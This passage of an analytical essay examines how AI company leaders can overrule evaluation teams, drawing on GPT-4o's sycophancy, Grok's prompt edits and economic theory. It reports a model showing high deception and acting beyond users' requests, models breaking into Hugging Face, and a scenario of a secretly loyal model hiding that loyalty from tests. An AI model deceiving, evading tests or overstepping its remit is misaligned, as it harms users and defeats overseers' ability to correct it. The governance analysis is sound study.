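This might help against an executive who secretly had a few engineers retrain the model to favour him. It would not help in the invented launch, because a chief executive who openly overrules the evaluation team is using the official process. It also works only if training succeeded, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The constitution also does not give the model the last word in an ordinary dispute. Claude may decline to take part in an abhorrent project,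 but it may not use deception or sabotage to prevent Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down.

Harmful use of the official process is the harder problem. Anthropic writes that it has internal mechanisms "intended to prevent official Anthropic channels from training and deploying Claude in harmful ways". It hopes to strengthen its policies on this, partly to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. It doesn't explain in that passage what the mechanisms are, who runs them or whether they could stop the chief executive.

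### What the model is trained towards

Officially, training should follow the specification, so whoever controls the specification also controls the aim of training. But the specification leaves many choices to the training team, such as which examples to use and how heavily to reward one quality over another. A leader could therefore change the model's behaviour considerably by asking the training team for a friendlier model, without editing the specification.

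Anthropic has a plan that might expose this. It intends to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training that is "out of line with the public Constitution". Noteworthy findings would go into the Risk Reports, where the board, the Trust and an outside reviewer could read them. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve those reports, so a finding about either of them would need their approval to appear.

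In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer will probably need controls that keep even its chief executive from getting around its internal usage rules. Few companies have said so plainly that the person in charge is a possible source of danger. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unless its competitors do too.

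The chief executive's influence over training was easy to see in late 2026, when Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before pre-training, was improving its training data, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay in an essay under his own name, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

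The announcement does not prove who made the decision, and the board may well have discussed it. From the published account, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic has replaced that commitment with narrower ones and stresses that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. A company with that freedom can also end a pause when it likes. In this case the leadership used its power in favour of caution, and the staff who wanted more time for safety work got it.

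The table shows the decisions at both companies. The board appears throughout the last column because ordinary company law lets it overrule the chief executive, whether or not a safety framework mentions the board.

| Matter | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release, where the risk is catastrophic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board |
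| Anthropic: the same, where marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve | Board |
| Anthropic: text of the constitution | Its authors, in practice | "Official processes", with no officer identified | Board |
| Anthropic: aims of training | No published procedure in the policy | The constitution sets the aim; the policy assigns no one to approve departures | Board |
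| OpenAI: release, where the harm could be severe | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Leadership | Board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision |
| OpenAI: text of the Model Spec and aims of training | Outside the Safety Advisory Group's usual remit | Chief executive, unless he has delegated the decision | Board |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At some companies the last word belongs to someone above the chief executive, such as an owner. Google DeepMind has its own safety framework, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version that covers more kinds of risk and refines how the company assesses them. But Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Google's management can overrule DeepMind's chief executive on a release. Google's management in turn answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet.

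Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and also controls most of the shareholders' votes. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Either man could sincerely give a release decision to a safety committee, but he could also take it back and replace any directors who tried to stop him. Only someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, could overrule him.

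## The ways a leader can overrule a team

An override is any act that defeats a team's decision or prevents the team from making a decision the company assigned to it. The leader can reverse the decision, change the standard behind it, bypass the team, remove its people, or deny it the time or resources it needs. A director, a court or a later chief executive can discover some of these acts much more easily than others.

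The leader's motive doesn't matter to the definition. A chief executive who cuts the evaluators' budget to save money may weaken their work as much as one who cuts it to silence them. Persuasion doesn't count as overruling. If the chief executive shows the evaluators that half of their "poor" test essays were actually good, and they withdraw their finding because they agree, the decision is still theirs. But it is hard to be sure they agree when the chief executive also sets their pay.

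An override also requires a leader's involvement. An engineer who slips a change past the reviewers breaks the procedure, but this is an override only if a leader ordered the change or found out and let it stand. An override can be right. The head of training in the invented launch may be correct that the tests are too harsh, and somebody has to be able to correct an evaluation team's mistakes.

### Five ways to launch on Friday

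The chief executive could read the report on Thursday, decide that the model's praise is reasonable, reverse the finding and approve the launch. Or the chief executive could accept that the model flatters users and launch it anyway because a delay would cost too much. In both cases, the evaluators report a failure on Wednesday and the model goes on sale on Friday. Anyone who has the report can see that the chief executive overruled the evaluators, even if the chief executive wrote nothing down.

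A leader can overrule evaluators less visibly by changing the standard they use. If a model fails for praising weak work, the chief executive could replace the specification's sentence against such praise with one that asks the model to encourage beginners. The evaluators would then grade the same answers again, and the model would pass. The final report would support the launch, and a reader would need the earlier version of the specification and the date of the change to notice anything odd. Outsiders can compare versions if the company publishes them, but they usually can't see a change to a private pass mark. Companies have good reasons to revise their standards, and they often learn from a failed test that a standard was badly written. A revision is more suspicious when it lets a model that has just failed pass than when it first applies to the next model.

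The chief executive could have bypassed the evaluators by launching on Tuesday, before they reported. The company could also call the release a minor update or a limited trial, if its procedure exempts those, or test the model with one set of instructions and sell it with another. After a bypass, a report is missing, but only someone who knows that the procedure required it will notice.

The chief executive could also dismiss the head of evaluation on Thursday and appoint someone from the training team, who could then withdraw the report for further work. Colleagues will notice, and the press may too, but the company will probably call the change a reorganisation, and the real reason may be hard to prove. A dismissal also has a longer effect than a single reversal, because the remaining evaluators will remember it when they write their next report.

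A leader who weakens a team by denying it resources has to do so before the team produces a result. Suppose the company tolerates flattery in 5 per cent of answers, and the model actually flatters in 10 per cent. The evaluators ask to test 5,000 answers, but the chief executive gives them enough time and computing power for only 50. With 50 answers, the model will come in under the limit by luck about one time in nine, whereas with 5,000 it practically never would. Even if the evaluators find five flattering answers among the 50, the head of training can fairly reply that a model within the limit would do at least that badly about one time in ten. The chief executive then only has to interpret an uncertain result, rather than reverse a clear failure. The refused request is evidence of what happened if the evaluators made it in writing, and so is their report if it explains how little they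 were able to test.

### When the team anticipates the leader

Sometimes the chief executive doesn't have to do anything to overrule the team. The evaluators know about the Friday date, so they pick slightly better essays for the test, and the model's praise is more often deserved. They describe a doubtful answer as "warm". Each choice is defensible, and the model passes. The chief executive may sincerely believe that the team was free to object.

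This has the same result as an override and leaves almost no trace, even though the leader has not acted. It may well follow from an earlier override, because a team whose last head lost her job over an unfavorable report already knows the risk of writing another. The most reliable way to detect it is probably to have people who don't depend on the chief executive repeat the test with their own questions.

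The number of recorded overrides is a poor measure of a team's independence, because a company with none may have a leader who respects the evaluators, or evaluators who have learned not to object.

### The GPT-4o update

The closest real case to the invented launch is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Most of the facts come from the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

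OpenAI had added a reward signal, a score that determines which answers training reinforces, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy all along, so the model moved away from the specification without anyone rewriting it.

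Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new version, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call it sycophantic, and the launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because users had responded well. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full withdrawal on Monday.

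Willison (2025), a blogger, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule its testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. The headline of ISPR's *Perils of presence* also says that the company overrode them. But this was at most a weak form of reversal, because the testers had expressed a doubt and had not failed the model. It is hard to blame a company much for preferring several favourable measurements to a vague feeling. OpenAI's process also gave such doubts little weight. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while the tests for deception were used mainly to track progress.

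OpenAI's account doesn't identify who made the decision. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. If the company in the invented launch had made the same promise, its chief executive would have to break or change it to launch on Friday.

### The joint safety board

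Microsoft says it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and they reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. Their investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, says Microsoft ran the test through its search engine, Bing, without telling the users. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Windows Central writes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

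The report and Microsoft's description could both be true, since a board can review a model that some users have already tried. A limited test is also easy to leave out of a review, because the staff running it can believe they haven't released anything yet.

If the report is accurate, the test bypassed the board, but whether it was an override depends on who at Microsoft approved it. A product team acting alone would have broken the procedure, while executives who approved the test, or learned of it and let it continue, would have overruled a board that Microsoft helped create. OpenAI was in a weak position either way, because it could advise Microsoft but did not run Bing.

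### Computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team needed this computing power for its experiments.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. *Sam Altman promised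 billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

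The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which the team's other leader, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had supported. If so, the team may have suffered because Sutskever, its main defender, had lost his influence. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, in which case OpenAI may never have budgeted for its promise.

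OpenAI's promise of computing power was vague enough for the company to deny breaking it. According to one source, nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. The promise was also based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips.

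It is less clear that OpenAI dissolved the team in order to overrule it. Sutskever left first, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing an approach that put more weight on testing the models under development. Leaders may legitimately prefer one kind of safety research to another, and the team had not delivered a verdict for them to overrule. If Kahn's sources are right, the leaders prevented the team from doing much of the work they had publicly assigned to it.

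Fortune (2024) names eight other safety researchers who left in the following months, including co-founder John Schulman. Outsiders can easily see a wave of departures, but people leave for many reasons, and those leaving OpenAI had a strong incentive not to explain theirs. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign an agreement under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company or acknowledged that this clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

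Leaders can ration time as they ration computing power. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports some researchers' claims that OpenAI had stopped testing rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. An outsider would find this hard to check, because a company can describe a hurried test and a thorough one in much the same words.

### Grok's instructions

A company can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message. The edit may take only a few minutes, which makes it an easy way to bypass reviewers.

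On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated matters such as baseball. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification". The company said someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning to direct Grok towards a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the change had "circumvented" its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

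xAI has admitted the bypass but did not identify the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Before the admission, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, and someone deleted many of Grok's replies. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

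The claim that the change was unauthorised is open to doubt. SpaceDaily pointed out that Musk had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". It also quoted a reply to a user in which Grok said its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise the subject. However, Musk's opinions are not evidence that he ordered the change, and a chatbot's account of where its instructions came from is unreliable.

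If Musk ordered the change, he overruled his own reviewers, and it would be odd to call it unauthorised when he controls the company. If an employee acted alone, he didn't overrule anyone. An employee might also have made the change because they anticipated what Musk would like, which no record of orders could reveal.

After the May incident, xAI promised more checks on changes to the prompt, and the company's prompts later appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Outsiders can look for suspicious edits there, but this only helps if the published prompt is the one the chatbot uses.

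In July 2025 Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged the toxic replies and that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who edits a prompt therefore can't be certain of the result, and evaluators who tested the model before the edit may need to test it again.

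The July incident resembles a change of standard, because the directive was part of what xAI told Grok to do. But removing the directive afterwards doesn't show that any team had objected to it, so the directive may have been an ordinary mistake.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them first.

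The timing was awkward for OpenAI. It made the announcement a day before its annual developers' conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He considers the suspicion that OpenAI only wanted publicity and points out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

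All three attribute the decision to the company, not to a person. Jain explained the decision, but she may not have made it. The leadership may have accepted a recommendation from her team to cancel the launch, or Altman may have decided before anyone made a recommendation. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without a government or other outside body. Altman at least let the cancellation stand.

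If the leadership accepted the testers' findings, it did not overrule the safety staff, although managers who wanted the October launch may feel that the company overruled them. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can accept a bad test result even when doing so sets the company back. It is weaker evidence that the company has become more willing to listen to its testers since the GPT-4o update. The Astra testers had poor results on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only an impression. OpenAI was also being watched much more closely by then, because its models had broken into the Hugging Face platform in July. Jackson credits the company for the decision but thinks it reckless to rely on private companies to keep making such choices.

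### Secret loyalties

Overruling is hardest to detect when the leader has no visible dispute with any team. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. One concern is that a leader could have a secret loyalty trained into a model. The model would appear to follow its specification and serve its users, but it would advance the leader's interests when it had an opportunity. The paper does not claim that any company has done this.

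If the chief executive in the invented company arranged this with a few trusted engineers, the specification team's text would stay the same, and most of the training team would do its usual work without knowing about the addition. The evaluators would test the model for flattery and everything else on their list, and it could pass every test without cheating, because none of the tests covered the loyalty. Even if the evaluators did look for the loyalty, a model capable enough to recognise a test might conceal it. The chief executive could then accept the evaluators' verdict and appear to respect it.

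The other forms of override leave evidence that a suspicious director could ask about, such as a failed report or a refused request. Evidence of a secret loyalty would be in the training records and the model itself, and the leader may control access to both. Users noticed Grok's behaviour in May 2025 within hours, but a hidden loyalty might affect only a few important decisions, perhaps long after the launch.

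A leader would find it hard to instil such loyalty in an AI model today. Training often produces behaviour that nobody intended, so the loyalty might appear at the wrong moment or fail to work at all. The leader would also need skilled helpers, any of whom might refuse or tell others. Davidson and his co-authors worry that AI will weaken this protection, because a leader who can give the work to AI systems needs fewer people to cooperate. If those systems also help to build later models, they could pass the loyalty on to them.

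Separating the teams would help only if it stopped a small group from secretly changing the training. A rule that keeps the trainers out of the evaluators' meetings doesn't do that. Someone outside the group would need to be able to inspect the training data, the code and the finished model, even if the chief executive wanted to stop them.

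## Whether separation matters when the leader can overrule

A sceptic could argue that separating teams beneath a leader checks nothing, because the leader can overrule any team's decision, and a check doesn't work if the person being checked can override it at will.

The first step is hard to dispute in an ordinary company. But the conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true, because the evaluators also check the trainers, who cannot overrule them. In the invented launch, the head of training would have to persuade the chief executive to ignore the report. The sceptic can answer that this would not be difficult, since the chief executive also wants to launch on Friday.

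The second premise is the weak one because it assumes that a check either stops the leader or does nothing. A check can also change what the leader knows before deciding, or give the leader more to lose from a decision, and people often don't do what they have the power to do.

### What separate teams find out

A leader can decide whether to ignore a flaw only after someone has found it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason why separate people may find more. Suppose an organisation must choose between two opposing causes or leave things as they are, and it can reward investigators only according to what it decides. An investigator who has found good evidence for one cause has little reason to look for evidence for the other. If he found it, the two would cancel out and the organisation would leave things as they are, just as if he had not investigated. Using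 two advocates, each rewarded when their own cause wins, avoids this problem.

A team that both trains and tests a model is in much the same position as the single investigator, because every flaw it finds undoes some of its own work. Separate evaluators don't have that reason to stop looking. The chief executive may still ignore what they find, but the sceptic assumes a leader who has already decided, and some chief executives would launch a model that flatters users only because nobody had told them about the flattery.

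Advocates have their own faults. An evaluation team that earns its bonus by failing models may exaggerate trivial problems and keep quiet about evidence that a model is fine.

The more serious objection is that evaluators who depend on the leader may report what the leader wants to hear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen in a firm that is only trying to make people work hard. If the firm cannot measure a worker's output, it has to rely on a supervisor's opinion of it. The supervisor compares the worker's report with what she already believes, so a worker who can guess her belief benefits from reporting something close to it, even if his own evidence suggests something different. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up performance pay, and accept less effort, in return for honest reports. The desire to conform also tends to centralise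 decisions, since there is little point in leaving a decision to someone who only repeats the boss's view.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty. They showed that well-designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, can secure both. But a chief executive who dislikes bad news has little reason to write such a contract.

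An adviser may also distort a recommendation when he and the leader want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a leader who can also reject them all. The adviser shares the leader's preferences except that he does not count what she gains from rejecting everything. He sometimes recommends a project that looks good to her over one he knows they would both prefer. In the invented launch, the evaluators might know of a thorough six-week repair and a superficial two-day one. If they expect the chief executive to refuse the long repair and launch the model as it is, they may recommend the short one.

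Pandering and conformity make a separate team less valuable, but still more valuable than a merged one. An evaluator who wants to please may describe a bad result gently, but a merged team may never run the test. Prendergast's problem also arises from subjective judgement of a worker's performance, so evaluators have less room to shade a result if they set the questions and the pass mark before they see the model.

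### Leaders who cannot look at everything

A chief executive with thousands of staff cannot review most of what they do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the best-known economic treatment of the problem, models a leader and a subordinate who must choose among several projects that look alike at first. Some of the projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the leader learns how good each project is, she picks her favourite and overrules the subordinate if he prefers another. If she doesn't learn this, she accepts his proposal because any change could be for the worse, which gives him real authority over the choice.

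Leaders accept more proposals this way when they have little time or many subordinates to supervise. Aghion and Tirole considered a product that will soon be obsolete, so each day the leader spends investigating reduces sales. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves the subordinate's proposal.

This probably describes many decisions inside an AI company well. Few chief executives have a view on which of several hundred tests to repeat or how to grade a borderline answer, so the evaluators' choice stands. But it fits the Friday launch badly, because Aghion and Tirole's leader has no favourite until she has looked into the options, while the chief executive in the invented case already wanted to launch before reading anything. Urgency then works against the evaluators, because it is a reason not to wait for them.

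The sceptic can also say that leaders investigate most carefully when the stakes are highest. In Aghion and Tirole's own equations, the leader investigates more when she has more to gain from the right choice and when the option her subordinate prefers is less likely to suit her. A finding that would delay a company's main product by two months meets both conditions. So the sceptic can concede that separation matters for small decisions and still be right that it doesn't matter for large ones.

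### How supervision affects effort

Supervision also affects how hard the subordinate works. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader learns the answer with probability E and the subordinate learns it with probability e, which rises with his effort. He receives a private benefit b, such as satisfaction or a better career, if the company adopts the proposal he favours. His effort benefits him only when the leader has not learned the answer herself, so his expected benefit is (1 − E)eb.

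Suppose that effort costs him e²/2, so that each further bit of effort costs more than the last. He then chooses e to maximise

(1 − E)eb − e²/2.

A little more effort adds (1 − E)b to his expected benefit and e to his cost. He stops when the two are equal, which gives

e = (1 − E)b.

He may also benefit when the leader picks her own favourite, but that benefit doesn't depend on his effort, so it doesn't affect how much effort he chooses. The cost e²/2 is a convenient special case of Aghion and Tirole's more general one, and it works if b is at most 1. The table uses b = 0.8.

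| Leader's chance of learning the answer (E) | Subordinate's chance (e) | Chance that at least one of them learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, a leader who informs herself half the time leaves the company less well informed than one who never does. She has to inform herself 75 per cent of the time to make up for the effort she has discouraged. In return, she more often gets the option she prefers. This trade-off between initiative and control is Aghion and Tirole's main subject.

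If the leader gave up the power to overrule, the subordinate would choose e = (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of his benefit he can expect when the company adopts the leader's preferred option instead of his own. With E and β both at 0.5, his chance of learning the answer would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Aghion and Tirole reach the odd conclusion that a firm does best when its leader has somewhat more subordinates than she can properly supervise. Nobody would believe her if she simply promised not to interfere, but they can believe that she is too busy to do so.

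The power to overrule may also make subordinates more secretive. A subordinate who shares useful information makes the leader's own investigation easier, and a well-informed leader is more likely to overrule him. He does better to keep quiet if their aims are far apart, but may share what he knows if their aims are close, since he then has less to fear. Evaluators who distrust their leader will therefore tell her less, even though she may need the information most.

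These results apply to tasks where the subordinate has to discover something nobody knew. Aghion and Tirole contrast these with cases where everyone knows in advance what misconduct would be, such as a manager embezzling money. In those cases, closer supervision improves behaviour. Evaluation involves both kinds of task. A leader who checks that the evaluators asked all 5,000 questions will probably get more careful work, but regularly second-guessing their findings may discourage them from looking for faults nobody has listed yet.

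The size of the effect is also unknown, since the paper offers a theory but little measurement. Some evaluators would work just as hard under a leader who often overruled them, because they care about the truth or their standing among other researchers.

### What an override costs the leader

An override can damage a leader's reputation. Evaluators may resign, customers may go elsewhere, and a regulator may look into it. Aghion and Tirole add that overruling subordinates now discourages their effort later, so a patient leader with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only "in important matters". A leader who expected to make just one such decision would have no reason to hold back.

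Reputation protects a team only if somebody learns of the override. *Accountability and Administrative Structure* (Kitrosser, 2009) describes an override that could easily have stayed secret. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could decline to consider regulating greenhouse gases from new vehicles only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding. The agency's administrator assembled at least 60 officials to respond. By December they had drafted a finding that the gases endanger the environment, along with a proposed rule, in a document of nearly 300 pages. The administrator approved it, and the agency emailed it to the White House for review. The White House declined to open the email and ordered the agency to retract it. The EPA shelved the finding and the following summer only asked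 for public comments.

The White House never had to reject the finding or explain what was wrong with it. Outsiders know what happened because EPA staff told journalists and members of Congress. Some agencies are more open. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has published some of its leaders' overrides, but a company usually has no duty to publish its own.

The case also shows a benefit of separate staff. They had produced a dated document with a conclusion, and they knew enough to tell others it existed. If political appointees had done the science themselves, they might have left nothing to leak. Kitrosser argues that an agency's decisions combine law, expertise and politics, and that some separation of functions helps the public tell them apart. If scientists work under heavy political pressure, nobody outside can know whether a scientific conclusion is really a political one.

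The same reasoning applies to an AI company. A merged team's report that the model is ready combines a measurement with a business judgement. With a separate evaluation team, a director who sees the evaluators' report can at least tell that the results were bad and that the chief executive launched anyway. But the chief executive may decide who receives that report.

### Counting the flaws that ship

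A calculation shows how often the leader can overrule a separate evaluation team before it does worse than a merged one. Suppose the separate team catches a share c of a model's flaws, and the leader overrules a share r of those catches. The company then fixes a share c(1 − r) of the flaws and ships the model with the remaining 1 − c(1 − r).

If the evaluators catch 80 per cent of the flaws and the leader overrules a quarter of those catches, the company fixes 60 per cent of the flaws and ships 40 per cent. A merged team that catches only half of the flaws but is never overruled ships 50 per cent, so the separate team does better. If r is the share of catches the leader overrules, the two teams do equally well when 0.8(1 − r) = 0.5, that is, when r = 0.375. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to refute the sceptic's second premise as a general claim, because the leader has the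 power to overrule any of the evaluators' findings and the company still ships fewer flaws than it would with a merged team.

The calculation understates the separate team's advantage in one way, because a leader might overrule a merged team too. If the leader overruled both at the same rate, short of always, the team that catches more flaws would do better. It overstates the advantage in another way, because it assumes that the evaluators work equally hard however often they are overruled. Suppose instead that they respond like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, so that their catch rate is 0.8(1 − r). When the leader overrules a quarter of their catches, they catch only 60 per cent of the flaws. The company fixes 45 per cent and ships 55 per cent, which is worse than with the merged team. The break-even rate of overruling falls from 37.5 per cent to about 21 per cent.

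The average also doesn't show how serious the shipped flaws are. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 10 of them serious. The evaluators catch 80 per cent of each kind, so they report 72 minor flaws and 8 serious ones. The leader overrules 20 of the 80 reports, still a quarter, but these include 6 of the 8 serious flaws. The company then ships 40 flaws, 8 of them serious. The merged team, which catches half of each kind, would ship 50 flaws, but only 5 of them would be serious.

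The leader would probably overrule more often when the stakes are high. A serious flaw tends to take longer to repair, so accepting the report means a longer delay. The leader is also more likely to study a serious flaw closely and form her own opinion, whereas she may approve the repair of a minor one without reading about it. A company that has promised its investors a new product may also be most reluctant to delay the model that most people will use.

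But a serious flaw can also harm the company, so a leader who expects lawsuits or a scandal has a selfish reason to listen. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies sometimes accept very costly findings. The danger is greatest when a delay would hurt the company immediately, while the harm from the flaw would fall on other people or come much later. For flaws of that kind, the sceptic is close to right, and whether a separate team does any good depends mostly on the leader's character.

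### Why someone should be able to overrule

So far r has included only real flaws that the leader chose to ship. Evaluators also report flaws that aren't there. A leader who overruled a quarter of all reports, and was right every time, would damage only the evaluators' morale. Such a leader is difficult to tell from a reckless one by counting overrides.

Policies must also be compatible. One group of evaluators may fail a model for refusing too many medical questions, while another fails it for answering too many. Each may be applying its own standard correctly. If both had a veto, the company might never release a model, so it needs someone who can decide how much caution is enough.

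Someone also has to answer for the result, which is partly why Congress exempted agency heads from the separation rules. If evaluators had the last word and made a bad decision that ruined the company, the directors could reasonably ask why they had entrusted the company to people they hardly knew. A chief executive who could not overrule the evaluators could fairly deny blame for the decision.

But a person can be responsible for a decision without making it. Strauss (2007), in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, draws this distinction for the US President, and attorneys general have disagreed about it for two centuries. In 1823 William Wirt advised that the President should supervise the officers to whom Congress had given duties, not perform those duties himself. In 1855 Caleb Cushing advised that no department head could lawfully act against the President's will. Strauss agrees with Wirt.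 When Congress tells the EPA to decide a question about air quality, the President may press the agency and demand its opinion in writing, but the decision belongs to the agency.

The constitutional argument does not directly apply to a company, whose board can give its chief executive whatever powers it likes, but the distinction is still useful there. A company could let the chief executive decide whether to launch a model but not whether it had passed its tests. The chief executive could then say that the model flatters users too much and that the company will sell it anyway. This keeps most of the value of the power to overrule, since the chief executive can still set priorities and discount a test that seems too harsh, and loses only the ability to make a failed test look like a pass.

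### The patent judges and their director

*United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case on patent judges, arose because no superior in the judges' agency could reverse their decisions. Anyone who objects to a patent can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to reconsider it. The office's director decides whether to open a trial, and three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board conduct it. Arthrex, a maker of surgical devices, lost a patent in such a trial. By law, only the board could rehear a case, so the director could not reverse the result.

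The Court held that this arrangement broke the Constitution's rules on appointments. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges, but only Senate-confirmed officers may make final decisions of this kind for the executive branch. As a remedy, the Court let the director, who is Senate-confirmed, review the judges' decisions.

The government argued that the director could already influence cases, for example by choosing the judges on a panel. The Court thought this made matters worse, because a party would get neither an impartial decision from experts nor an open decision for which a politically accountable officer took responsibility. By this reasoning, an open override is better than a hidden one, and the same is probably true in a company.

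Directors have used their new power sparingly. Managing IP's *What does USPTO director review really change?* followed 100 cases that had been waiting for the Court's decision. By 30 November 2021, the office had decided ten requests for review in those cases, granting one and denying nine. According to Winston & Strawn's *USPTO Director Review Insights And PTAB Policy Shifts* (2025), the office granted seven requests and denied 53 in the first quarter of 2025, a grant rate of about 12 per cent. The share of decisions that directors reversed may be lower, because a director who agrees to review a case may leave the result unchanged.

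The low override figures do not prove that directors respect the judges, because judges who expect to be overruled may censor themselves. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone counting overrides must correct for this, which is impossible from the totals alone.

Directors changed far more results by taking decisions away from the judges in advance. The law had always let the director choose whether to open a trial, but Morrison Foerster's *The Director Decides* notes that earlier directors had delegated that decision to the board. In March 2025 the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, took back part of it. WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Memorandum Regarding Director Institution of AIA Proceedings* (2025) explains that the director would first decide whether to refuse a petition on discretionary grounds, meaning reasons other than the strength of the challenge. Three judges would then consider only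 the petitions the director had not refused.

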